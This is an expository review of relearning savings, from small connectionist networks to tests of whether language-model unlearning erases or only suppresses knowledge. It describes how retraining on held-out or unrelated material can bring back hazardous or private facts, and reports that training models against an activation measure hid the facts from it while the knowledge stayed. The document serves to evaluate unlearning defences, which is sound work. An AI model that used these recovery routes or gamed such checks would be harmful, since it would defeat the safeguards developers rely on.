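Held-out recovery seems to show that retraining a network on some old material helps it recover other old material. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that training on entirely new material can have a similar effect. They taught 100 random pairs to the same kind of network that Hinton and Plaut used, then damaged its memory of them by training it on five new pairs for 400 epochs. Next, they trained it on another five new pairs and tracked its performance on the original 100.

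Performance on the original pairs improved after the first epoch in 241 of 380 runs, or 63.4 percent, but after the fifth epoch fewer than half of the runs were still ahead. In a second experiment, Harvey and Stone damaged the memory with random noise of about the same size. Performance improved after the first epoch in 65.3 percent of these runs, and more than half were still ahead after 50 epochs. All 380 runs in each experiment started from the same original set and reused 20 small sets of new pairs, so they were not fully independent. Harvey and Stone reported how often performance improved, but not by how much.

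Their explanation, again geometric, treats the original solution as the center of a circle and the damaged weights as a random point on its edge. Training on new material moves the weights toward a new solution outside the circle. From most points on the edge, a straight path to the new solution first cuts through the circle, so the weights come closer to the original solution before they move away from it. The path leads straight outward only from the part of the edge that faces the new solution.

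If the new solution is 1.41 times as far from the center as the edge is, that part makes up a quarter of the circle. For a sphere in three dimensions, it makes up about 15 percent of the surface. The share keeps shrinking as dimensions are added. A network has one dimension for each weight, so with thousands of weights, nearly every path should cut through.

The actual figure, about 65 percent, is far below that prediction. Harvey and Stone point out that training doesn't follow a straight line and that damage from new learning may not be random in direction. They add that many sets of weights may solve the new task equally well, in which case the network may move to the nearest one.

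The two-weight example illustrates the same effect. Suppose that instead of relearning A, the network learns a new item with the same input, (1, 0), and a correct output of 0.5. This sets w₁ to 0.5, and B's average error falls from 1 to 0.73. If the new item's correct output is 1, B's average error stays at 1, and if it is 2, the error rises to 2.08. New learning can undo some of the damage by accident, but relearning A returns w₁ to exactly the right value.

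Hinton suggested to Harvey and Stone another possible cause of the fall in error on held-out items. A damaged network may give extreme, wrong outputs. If the correct output is 1 and the network gives 0, the squared error is 1. Any training that makes the network's outputs less extreme might move this one to 0.5 and reduce the error to 0.25, although 0.5 contains no information about the right answer. A fall in error on held-out items is therefore weaker evidence of memory than a rise in correct answers. It also helps to compare the fall with the effect of training on an equal amount of new material.

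### When recovery can be expected

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) proved conditions under which relearning some items should restore others. The network has any number of input units, one output unit and no hidden units. It learns two sets of items perfectly, random damage shifts its weights, and it then relearns one set perfectly. Stone and Jupp call it free-lunch learning when performance on the other set also improves.

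They prove that this is more likely than not, and the two-weight example illustrates the argument. The damaged points (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are mirror images across the line w₁ = 0, where A is correct. Relearning A moves either point to their midpoint, (0, 1), so B ends with the same error in both cases. Because the error is a square, B's error at the midpoint can't exceed the average of its errors at the two starting points. Here the starting errors are 1.96 and 0.04, which average 1, and the final error is 0.64. So if relearning makes B worse from one point, it must make B better from the other.

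Damage is equally likely to lead to either point, so B is at least as likely to recover as to deteriorate. For some pairs of points, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), B recovers from both, which makes recovery more likely overall. If damage could move the weights to any point on the circle through the four points in the table, B would improve in about 61 percent of cases. For networks with two weights and randomly chosen items, Stone and Jupp give an average of 68 percent.

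Recovery becomes more likely as the number of weights and items grows. With 100 weights and 100 random items, of which the network relearns half, the formula gives a probability of recovery of at least 90 percent. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 items, it is at least 99 percent. The probability approaches 100 percent as long as the numbers of relearned and remaining items both keep growing in proportion to the number of weights, because lucky and unlucky cases average out.

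Stone and Jupp also calculated how much relearning some items reduces the error on the others. Relearning removes only the part of the damage that affects the relearned items. When a network with n weights relearns n₂ random items, that part is on average n₂/n of the total, and the error on the other items falls by the same fraction. A network with 100 weights that relearns 90 of 100 items removes 90 percent of the average error on the remaining ten. With 1,000 weights, it would remove only 9 percent. Spare weights make recovery weaker because most of the damage lies in directions that the relearned items don't affect.

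The proof assumes that the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, whereas most networks transform that sum further. The two sets together can't contain more items than the network has weights, or the network might not be able to store them all perfectly. The damage must be equally likely in every direction, like random noise. The results about size and probability also assume that the inputs point in random directions.

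Stone and Jupp argue that the effect should occur in all systems that store many items in the same connections, but they accept that their results may not apply to some kinds of network. The condition on damage may be the hardest to meet in practice, because developers who train a language model to forget something change its weights in a chosen direction.

The theorem also shows that learning new items can't, on average, improve performance on the untouched set more than relearning old ones does, provided the new items are as numerous as the old ones and equally random. This gives Harvey and Stone's finding a practical use, because training one copy of the network on old items and another on new ones would show how much of the recovery depends on the old items in particular.

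Some evidence suggests that the same effect occurs in people. In a 2001 experiment that Stone and Jupp describe, people learned the positions of letters on a nonstandard keyboard, forgot some of them, and then relearned only some of the positions. Their memory of the positions they had not relearned improved too. As the theorem predicts, learning new positions helped less. Other studies have not always found such recovery.

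Improvement on held-out items can also come from ordinary generalization, which, unlike recovery, does not depend on the original learning. If both sets follow the same rule, a network that learns enough examples from one set can answer questions from the other without having seen them. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, criticized earlier accounts for not properly separating generalization from recovery.

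Random items separate the two. Suppose a network has never learned A or B, both its weights start at 0, and a coin toss decides whether the correct output for each item is 1 or −1. B's squared error starts at 1. Learning A sets w₁ to 1 or −1, which changes B's output to 0.6 or −0.6. B's error falls to 0.16 if this output has the correct sign and rises to 2.56 if it doesn't. Both outcomes are equally likely, so learning A raises B's average error to 1.36. In the network that had once learned both items, relearning A reduced B's average error to 0.64. The earlier learning accounts for this difference, because it left the weights at a random distance from a point that was right for both items.

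Recovery of random items is therefore good evidence that some of the old structure is still in the weights, provided that the recovery exceeds what new material would produce. This evidence is about averages, so a test needs many items or many damaged copies of the network. A failure to recover is harder to interpret, because the missing items may be gone or the retrained items may not have shared enough weights with them.

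### Networks that get better at learning

The networks described so far lost their memory and relearned it only once. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) studied a network that relearned the same tasks many times. The network answered yes-or-no questions about images of colored, textured shapes, such as whether there was a red object. Davidson and Mozer introduced ten questions one by one. At each stage, the network trained on the newest question and all the earlier ones until it answered each correctly for at least 95 percent of images it had not trained on. They repeated the simulation 180 times.

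The effort needed to bring an old task back to 95 percent fell roughly as a power law of the number of times the network had trained on it, so each doubling of that number reduced the effort by about the same percentage. Relearning a task almost always took less training than learning it the first time. The exception was the first task, which took more training to restore after the second was introduced than it had taken originally, giving it a negative savings score at that stage.

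But new tasks also became easier to learn. Although the second took longer than the first, each later task took less training than the one before. Mixing questions about color, shape and texture in the same sequence made little difference to this pattern, except in the first two tasks. Davidson and Mozer infer that the network was mainly getting better at processing images in general.

Like a person's practice at memorizing, this improvement can inflate a savings score. If a task first took 1,000 training examples and later takes 400 to relearn, the score is 60 percent. But if an equally difficult new task now takes 600 examples, the network would have needed 400 fewer examples even if it had retained nothing from the old task. Compared with the new task, relearning saves only 200 out of 600 examples, or 33 percent.

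Better learning explained only part of the fall in effort. Davidson and Mozer also copied the network's weights at the start of each stage and trained the copy only on the newest task. The more often the network had relearned an old task, the more slowly the copy forgot it.

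## Relearning tests of language models after unlearning

The networks in these simulations forgot as a side effect of damage or new learning. Developers of language models sometimes want a model to forget, because it has memorized private data or copyrighted text, or learned dangerous information. Retraining from scratch without this material would cost too much, so they try unlearning, which adjusts the weights of the trained model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on the unwanted text at each step.

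Relearning has become an established way to check whether unlearning has erased knowledge or only suppressed it, according to *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026).

The most direct test is to retrain the model on the removed items and measure how quickly it answers correctly again. But the retraining text contains the answers, so even a model that had lost them completely could reach a perfect score. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from earlier work in which researchers retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books. Their test included a question about who Harry's friends are, which those books answer.

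Counting gradient steps can show how much knowledge a model retained only if researchers know how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider the lack of such a baseline the main weakness of this approach. Some unlearning methods also deliberately slow fine-tuning, which can make suppressed knowledge look erased.

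### Testing facts left out of the retraining

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by never showing the model the answers they test. Their held-out relearning test works as follows:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Split them at random into a retraining set and a test set.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the retraining set only.
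5. Ask the model about the facts in the test set.
6. Give the original model the same retraining and compare the two scores.

If the unlearned model answers far more test questions correctly after retraining than it would by guessing, the answers must have been in its weights already, because the retraining text did not contain them. As in the small networks, reversing the damage to one set of facts may also reverse the damage to the other.

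Deeb and Roger also define what complete erasure would mean. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine a second world in which the answer is 1949 instead of 1948 and nothing else is different. If developers in both worlds train a model and then erase this fact, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which world a model comes from. With Y for the correct answer, θ for the weights after training and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

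I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Accuracy on the test set serves as a practical estimate. High accuracy means that the weights still contain information about the answers. Accuracy near the level of guessing makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since another method might recover more.

Most of Deeb and Roger's experiments used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights. Three of their four question sets covered facts from pretraining, the initial training on general text: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge from which they removed overlapping questions. The fourth covered random birthdays for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning.

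They tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on text the model should keep. RMU disrupts the model's activations when it processes the unwanted topic. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For the main comparison, they chose settings that reduced accuracy on other questions by no more than 5 percent. They then retrained each model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others, trying six learning rates and keeping the best result.

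The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test set after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, it was at least 88 percent with every method. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because the questions were multiple-choice with four options, and guessing alone gets a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 80 percent and the unlearned model 70, the recovery rate would be 88 percent, but the unlearned model would have recovered only 45 of the 55 points above guessing, or 82 percent. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge remained after unlearning.

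For the birthdays, however, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35 percent after the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, this control would have a recovery rate of about 31 percent, so the test detected little or no remaining knowledge after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Tests on facts taught this way may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is, but the evidence comes from only one set of facts.

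They also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 percent accuracy. During unlearning they changed only the second half, so the first half kept what it had learned. The model also had to retain other birthdays, which prevented it from suppressing all birthdays. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the unwanted birthdays to 35 percent, and retraining quickly restored it to 83 percent. The held-out test can therefore detect even quite selective suppression, at least in a model built for the purpose.

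### Names missing from the retraining text

Hu and colleagues had published a similar result a few months earlier. One of their experiments used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They applied gradient ascent to 200 questions and answers about ten authors, then retrained the model on a sample that left out one chosen book by each author. The unlearned model gave "Tensor Law" as the title of one of these books, but after retraining it again gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan".

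In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on Harry Potter material and then trained it to give alternative answers. The retraining text left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". In both experiments, retraining brought back the missing names in more than 70 percent of cases after shallow unlearning, which had moved the model only slightly from its original state. The names returned less often after deeper unlearning.

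On TOFU, recovery fell at every depth of unlearning once retraining went beyond 40 steps. The model may have begun to repeat the retraining text, which contained only other titles. Researchers who test a model only at the end of a long retraining run can miss knowledge that was recoverable earlier.

These names are also more closely related to the retraining text than Deeb and Roger's facts are, since the text concerns the same authors or story. To study such associations, Hu and colleagues had a model memorize strings of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred at least once. They unlearned the strings until the model stopped producing this pair, then retrained it on strings cut off at "Anthony". The table gives the percentage of 100 test prompts that led the model to produce the pair.

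| Retraining steps | 1 occurrence in the original data | 3 occurrences | 5 occurrences | 7 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 steps | 0 | 1 | 17 | 48 |
| 17 steps | 0 | 23 | 97 | 100 |

The zeros for a single occurrence don't prove that the model had lost the pair, because retraining on "Anthony" may be a poor way to recover a weak association. In a comparison of retraining texts, English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in every case, English female names in 20 percent of cases, and gibberish in 9 percent. The recovery with gibberish resembles Harvey and Stone's finding that training on unrelated material can undo some damage.

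Both studies date from 2024 and used models with at most 8 billion weights. They are good evidence that the unlearning methods of the time mostly suppressed knowledge, but they can't show whether later methods do better.

### A method that withstood retraining

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, developed a method that held up much better. They train the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the unwanted facts and to keep its original answers to other questions. For both aims they minimize the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When the model still gives the refusal a probability of only 1 percent, the push toward refusal is less than one-fortieth as strong as with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative. This gentler start allows unlearning to continue longer without ruining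 the model.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The model had learned these facts in pretraining, so the result can't be explained by fine-tuned facts being weakly learned. The researchers asked each question in 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions and answers before it, and counted the fact as known if any version produced the right answer. By this standard, 76 percent of the facts counted as known before unlearning and none did afterward.

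In the held-out test, they retrained the unlearned model on two of the events and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The original model would have answered about 46 if it knew these three events as well as it knew the whole set. In a smaller test on the Salem trials alone, they retrained the model on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions. It then answered 0 of the remaining 18, 1 of the remaining 15 and 1 of the remaining 10, respectively.

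If retraining doesn't bring the knowledge back, the knowledge may be gone, or the retraining may have been too weak. Singh and colleagues also retrained models on general facts unrelated to the five events, and on questions about related events that the models were supposed to remember. Neither set was meant to teach the unwanted facts. The table gives the percentage of the unwanted facts that each model knew.

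| Method and unlearning steps | Before retraining | After unrelated facts | After related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 200 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| Kullback–Leibler, 200 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU, 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| Jensen–Shannon, 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| Jensen–Shannon, 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

This retraining was strong enough to restore about half of the facts after gradient difference, so its failure with the new method is informative. Storing the unlearned model's weights at lower precision, which can reverse other kinds of unlearning, also recovered nothing. But the last two rows show that a good result before retraining can be weak evidence of unlearning. The two Jensen–Shannon models looked almost identical before retraining, but retraining on related facts restored 23 percent of the knowledge in one and 3 percent in the other. The additional 200 steps may have erased the remaining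 knowledge or put it beyond the reach of this retraining.

The held-out test may well have been too weak. It drew only 40 questions from two events, whereas Deeb and Roger used 628. They also warn that their test may fail if a model suppresses each fact in a different place, because retraining on some facts would then not restore the others. Training a model to refuse particular questions while preserving its answers to closely related ones might cause this kind of suppression. It would be useful to run the test on a model that refuses selectively in the same way but whose knowledge is known to be intact, as it is in the model with the unchanged first half.

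The form of the questions also matters. Hu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU easily relearned to answer multiple-choice questions, but they could not effectively restore its ability to complete sentences. Singh and colleagues asked open questions, which resemble the recall tests that people fail even when they can still recognize an answer. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions, which might have detected more retained knowledge.

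But even 9 of 60 might overstate what remained. Retraining probably makes the model more willing to guess instead of answering "No idea", and the strict scoring gives it about 30 chances at each question. Retraining a never-taught control on the same two events would show how many answers come from guessing, but Singh and colleagues reported no control model for this test. The Salem figures are too small to decide much, since one correct answer out of ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to over 40 percent.

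There is good evidence that this method resists retraining far better than the older ones. The evidence that it erases knowledge is much weaker, because it depends on the assumption that 40 questions were enough to bring out whatever the model still knew.

### Resistance or general breakdown

A model can also fail to recover because unlearning has damaged it too badly to answer anything. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, gradient ascent reduced knowledge of the unwanted facts to zero, a perfect score for forgetting, but the model also answered none of the questions about related events. Its accuracy on a general exam fell from 59.6 to 23.4 percent, about the level of guessing. The Jensen–Shannon model scored 57.7 percent on the same exam, so general damage does not explain its resistance to relearning.

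Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose identifying such breakdown from inside the model. For each weight, they calculate how strongly a small change would affect the model's error on a given text, then square this sensitivity and average it over many texts. They compare the results before and after unlearning. A large shift means that the model now processes that kind of text differently, but it doesn't show that the model has lost any knowledge.

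They make this comparison for the unwanted material, for related material that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. They classify the unlearning as globally destructive if the general text shifts about as much as the rest, and as a no-op if hardly anything shifts.

They then applied a fixed amount of retraining to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 and measured how much accuracy returned on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The three globally destructive versions regained at most 1.2 percentage points. The three no-op versions also barely changed, because they had lost almost nothing to begin with. The five versions with large shifts on the unwanted material and small ones on general text regained between 5.9 and 30.2 points. Low recovery alone would not have distinguished the broken models from the nearly unchanged ones, and neither group had unlearned successfully.

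Versions with larger shifts on the unwanted material tended to recover more. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 to 1, was 0.65 across all 11 versions and 0.68 among the eight that were not globally destructive. Part of the correlation is almost automatic, because the three no-op versions had small shifts and nothing to regain.

The other versions also differed in how much accuracy they had lost on the benchmark. One called DPO had the largest shift of the five on the unwanted material but had lost only 9 percent of its original accuracy, while the version that regained the most had lost 54 percent. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that structural change predicts what share of the lost knowledge will return. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large shift does not guarantee lasting removal.

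Breaking a model doesn't always prevent it from relearning, either. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on other questions fell to 25 percent, and retraining still restored much of the unwanted knowledge. Whether a broken model relearns probably depends on the kind of damage and the amount of retraining. To interpret a low score, researchers need to know whether the model could still answer other questions before and after retraining.

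### Forecasting recovery

Retraining every model to find out what it has retained takes a lot of compute. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast recovery from a model's activations instead. They used 398 publicly available models, each of which had unlearned some of TOFU's fictional authors by one of eight methods.

Their measure, called J-Access, starts with questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. It uses only questions for which the model does not produce the name in its answer. At several middle and late layers, they translate the activations into a ranking of the words that the activations would make the model more likely to produce. If part of the name is among the top ten, they count the author as accessible. They then place the share of accessible cases, A, on a scale set by two reference models:

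J-Access = (A of the unlearned model − A of the never-taught model) / (A of the original model − A of the never-taught model)

A score of 1 means the names are as accessible as they were before unlearning, and 0 means they are no more accessible than in a model that never learned them. The median was 0.69, and in 85 percent of the models the names were more accessible than in the model that never learned them. Models trained with one of the methods that teach the answer "I don't know" had a median of 1.00, so by this measure that method changed the models' answers without making the names less accessible.

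Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of these models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They retrained the never-taught model in the same way and subtracted its gains, so that new learning would not count as recovery. J-Access had a correlation of 0.35 with the amount recovered and −0.70 with the number of steps needed, so more accessible knowledge tended to return in fewer steps. The correlation with steps is closer to relearning savings because it concerns effort, although the models were not retrained on the authors they were tested on. A version of J-Access that also included words from the answers had a correlation of 0.71 with the amount recovered when they compared models within each method.

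The forecast was weakest among models that had passed the standard behavioral test for forgetting, where its correlation with the amount recovered fell to 0.18. These are the models for which a forecast would be most useful, but a correlation this low would help a developer little in predicting whether one will relapse.

A separate measure, which transfers activations between models to see which ones still carry the forgotten facts, distinguished some models much more sharply. About 70 to 80 percent of the tested items returned where it indicated shallow unlearning, but where it indicated deep unlearning, 2.5 percent returned after gradient difference and none after RMU. The deep gradient-difference models kept as much general ability as the others, so their resistance to relearning doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model. Song and colleagues did not report general ability for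 the RMU models. The models had learned all of these facts through fine-tuning, but Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays suggest that facts learned in pretraining could be harder to remove.

J-Access also became unreliable when Song and colleagues trained models to lower the score as part of unlearning. Under the strongest pressure to lower it, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of items that returned after retraining rose from 28 to 39 percent. The training had kept names out of the activations that J-Access measures more effectively, without removing the knowledge. Developers who use such a measure as a check should therefore not train models to lower it.

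Even without that pressure, J-Access did not predict which facts would return. In the analysis that Song and colleagues had specified in advance, J-Access scored a fact that returned higher than one that did not 50.4 percent of the time. The best alternative, the probability the model gave to the correct answer before retraining, reached only 58 percent.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly blocks a route by which the model retrieves many facts at once. If so, how thoroughly the route is blocked would affect the model's overall recovery, while the details of the retraining would determine which facts come back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a similar division in models that lose old facts while learning new ones. The models lose access to all the old facts together and fairly quickly, while each individual fact erodes more slowly. This fits Song and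 colleagues' explanation, but the forgetting was not deliberate, and the evidence includes only one pretrained model.

Forecasts for single facts may work better when they take the coming retraining into account. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tests this in a much simpler kind of model, which stores facts as links between entities, such as a person and a birthplace. The method estimates how a later update will change the score of each forgotten fact. Estimated and actual changes had an ordinary correlation of 0.53 but a rank correlation of only 0.21. The 20% of facts with the highest forecasts recovered by an average of 0.459, compared with 0.003 for the 20% with the lowest. The method therefore seems to pick out facts that recover strongly but to rank the rest poorly. These results come from one update setting and one unlearning run.

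## Relearning compared with a model never taught the material

Deeb and Roger tested models on facts left out of the retraining, so they didn't need a baseline for relearning speed. The alternative is to measure how much training a never-taught control needs to learn the material. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes one such measure, the Anamnesis Index. The index is the number of epochs an unlearned model needs to come within a chosen margin of its original accuracy on the removed data, divided by the number a never-taught control needs. An index near 1 indicates effective unlearning, while a much lower value suggests that some information remains. If the unlearned model needs 6 epochs and the control needs 10, the index is 0.6, which corresponds to a savings score of 40 percent.

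The control is important because a model can appear to recover something it never knew. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class of images. They retrained only the last layer, using random points in the space of the model's internal representations instead of real images. They kept the classifier's own label for points it classified with high confidence and assigned the missing class to the points it was least confident about. After the same retraining on a 100-class dataset, classifiers that had never seen the missing class recognized 46.7 percent of its real images on average, while their accuracy on the other classes fell from 80 to 73 percent. The features they had learned from other images were apparently enough to identify much of the missing class.

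Classifiers unlearned with the methods Finetune and Bad Teacher recovered, on average, 33.5 percent and 97.1 percent of the images, respectively. Compared with the control, only the Bad Teacher figure looks like retained knowledge, but without that comparison the Finetune figure would too. The Finetune classifier did score higher than its control for at least one class.

An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than the control. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a handwritten digit produced it less often after 50 relearning updates than a generator that had never seen it. With photographs of celebrities, every unlearned generator recovered more than the control. The control started with no information about the digit, so the unlearned generators couldn't have had less, and their slower relearning must have another cause. Perhaps unlearning left their weights in a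 state from which the digit is harder to learn.

### What the control has to match

Suppose a researcher teaches a model that something called Myrorak has the element zoridium, and the model later forgets it. The control model should be trained on the same names, answers and question wordings, but never on the correct pairing, much as Nelson's shuffled pairs reused the old numbers and nouns. If the control had never seen either word, the taught model might relearn faster only because it had already been trained to produce the word "zoridium" or to answer questions about elements.

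The control also needs the same amount of training. Davidson and Mozer's network became better at learning new tasks with practice, so a control with less practice could learn slowly for reasons unrelated to the lost material. Both models must also use the same settings for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Common optimizers such as AdamW adjust each step using a running record of earlier gradients, so a model that begins relearning with an old record may change at a different rate from one that begins with an empty record, even at the same learning rate.

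The taught model and the control are hardest to match on their behavior before relearning. If the taught model still assigns the right answer a probability of 40 percent and the control assigns it 10 percent, the taught model has less to relearn, but an ordinary test would have found that difference. Measuring savings adds the most information when the two models behave alike before relearning and then improve at different speeds.

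### Taught, exposed or taught a wrong answer

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhe Zhou matched everything on this list except present behavior. Zhou made up 576 facts from six kinds of question, with eight possible answers to each question and 12 names for each answer. The facts were for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Zhou rejected the 12.6 percent of candidate facts for which the model ranked the intended answer first before training. Zhou used 384 of the 576 facts to choose settings and thresholds, and the other 192 for the final measurements.

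Each fact could have one of three histories. The table gives typical training statements for the fact that Myrorak's element is zoridium.

| History | First group of statements | Second group of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | Myrorak's element is zoridium. | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. |
| Exposed only | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. | Dalooq's element is zoridium. |
| Taught a wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium. | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. |

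The exposed-only model's training data contains both "Myrorak" and "zoridium", but never together. Across separate training runs, each fact was assigned to each training history in turn, so an easy fact could not favor one history. Training stopped only when all the models in a group passed a set of checks at the same point, such as answering at least 90 percent of their taught facts correctly. All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with none of the old ones repeated.

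For the main test, Zhou used the checkpoints from step 100 of this stream, where forgetting was greatest. Each relearning run retrained one of these checkpoints on a single fact in two new wordings. Every run used a fresh optimizer and the same constant learning rate, and the test questions used wordings that the retraining had not included.

The measure starts from p, the probability of the right answer when only the eight possible answers to the question are considered. Zhou converts p into log-odds:

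L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 when p is 50 percent and about 2.2 when p is 90 percent. Their unit is the nat. The gain after u updates is the rise in log-odds since relearning began:

g(u) = L(u) − L(0)

Zhou averages the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Savings is the average gain of the taught model minus the average gain of the exposed-only model:

S = ḡ(taught) − ḡ(exposed only)

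Suppose the taught model rises from −1.0 to an average of 1.2 during relearning, and the exposed-only model rises from −1.4 to 0.6. Their gains are 2.2 and 2.0, so the savings are 0.2 nats. The taught model starts 0.4 nats higher, but this difference doesn't count directly toward the savings because each model's gain is measured from its own starting point.

Zhou ran the experiment with three random seeds and obtained savings of 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats, a mean of 0.177. All three confidence intervals were above zero, so the effect is reliable for these models, but it is small. An extra 0.177 nats multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.19, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 54 percent.

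The exposed-only control leaves one alternative explanation. The taught model had practiced answering a question about Myrorak's element and the exposed-only model had not, so that practice might speed up learning any answer to the question. If so, a model taught a wrong answer should also learn the right one faster than the exposed-only model. When Zhou repeated the experiment with all three histories, the mean difference between the wrong-answer and exposed-only models was −0.002 nats. The taught model's advantage over the exposed-only model was 0.170 nats, close to the first result, although the interval for one of the three seeds now included zero.

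The wrong-answer control may hide a benefit from practice with the question, however, because a model that has learned "queltrium" must unlearn it before it can prefer "zoridium". The result of −0.002 therefore shows no sign of such a benefit but doesn't rule it out. Zhou suggests training a control model on the question without consistently teaching it one competing answer.

### How much training the earlier learning saved

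To express the advantage as training effort, Zhou counted the updates each model needed to assign the right answer a 90 percent probability. The taught models needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the exposed-only models. Another 192 invented facts, which none of the models had seen, took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to learn, so the saving was about 18 percent of the updates needed to learn a new fact.

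This percentage is less reliable than the result in nats. It compares the taught facts with 192 new ones, rather than comparing the same facts under different training histories. The models were tested after 2 and 4 updates but not after 3, so Zhou had to interpolate the median. For one of the three seeds, the interval for the saving included zero. The taught models also needed fewer updates partly because they started closer to the fixed threshold, whereas the measure based on gains subtracts the starting point.

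That head start was still considerable, because the forgetting was only partial. At step 100, the log-odds of the taught and exposed-only models still differed by about 0.4 nats, so the taught models' odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 times as high. Zhou reduced the difference to 0.09 nats by overwriting the facts with wrong answers at a high learning rate, but this damaged the models so badly that they could hardly predict text. When Zhou instead estimated statistically what the savings would be if the models had equal starting points, the estimates stayed positive for every seed. These estimates depend partly on extrapolation, since few facts may have had equal starting points in both histories.

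The advantage was also brief. It peaked after about two updates and had nearly disappeared by the 16th, when both kinds of model had almost finished learning the fact.

Zhou had intended to avoid the problem of partial forgetting by measuring savings only where models with the two histories behaved equivalently. One requirement was a Jensen–Shannon distance of at most 0.03 between their answers, but the smallest distance reached without damaging the models was about 0.042. Zhou then found that models with the same history but different random seeds were on average at least 0.040 apart, so even they would have failed the requirement. Missing the 0.03 limit is therefore not evidence that the two histories led to different behavior, but the remaining gap of 0.4 nats is.

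The savings score can mislead if researchers apply it before the taught models have forgotten anything. At the beginning of the stream, it was −4.89 nats because those models already knew the answers and had almost nothing to gain, while the exposed-only models still had to learn them. From step 50 to step 250, mean savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats, even as the difference in behavior shrank and partly grew back. In this range, how much a model had visibly forgotten was a poor guide to how much faster it would relearn. The evidence comes from a single small model and only from invented facts.

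### Speech models that change languages

Plantinga and colleagues found savings after much deeper forgetting. They used speech-to-text models to simulate the experience of adoptees who lose their first language. A 12-layer encoder turns the sound into internal representations, and a decoder turns these into words. In the main example, they trained the models on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French.

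After about 4,000 updates in French, the encoder's output was nearly useless to the decoder from the original German model. With this encoder, the decoder predicted the next piece of a German word correctly 25.9 percent of the time. With randomly shuffled input, it reached 25.4 percent by guessing from the preceding text. Some information about German might still have survived in the encoder in a form the old decoder could not use. In French, the models ended up almost exactly as accurate as models trained only on French, at 93.6 and 93.7 percent.

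Plantinga and colleagues then trained the models on German and counted the steps to 70 percent accuracy. The models that had once learned German needed 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only models (95 percent confidence interval 12.3 to 16.2 percent). To test whether any early change of language makes a model better at learning another one, they trained a second control on English and then French. The models with early German needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than this control (interval 10.9 to 14.8 percent).

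If the French-only models needed 1,000 steps, the models with early German would need 857, and the English-to-French models about 983. Most of the advantage therefore depends on early experience with German in particular, rather than with just any other language. English is closely related to German and shares some of its features, so a less similar control language might have helped even less.

### Where the speech models kept their advantage

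Plantinga and colleagues also looked for traces of German inside the encoder by training probes to identify speech sounds from each layer's activations. Across six changes of language, the probes did better on models that had once learned the tested language than on models that had started with a third language. This difference appeared in the early and middle layers, but there was no clear difference in the last four. The probes also did better on the third-language models than on models without early exposure to another language, but only in the early layers. These results suggest that part of what remained was useful for related languages in general and part was specific to the lost one.

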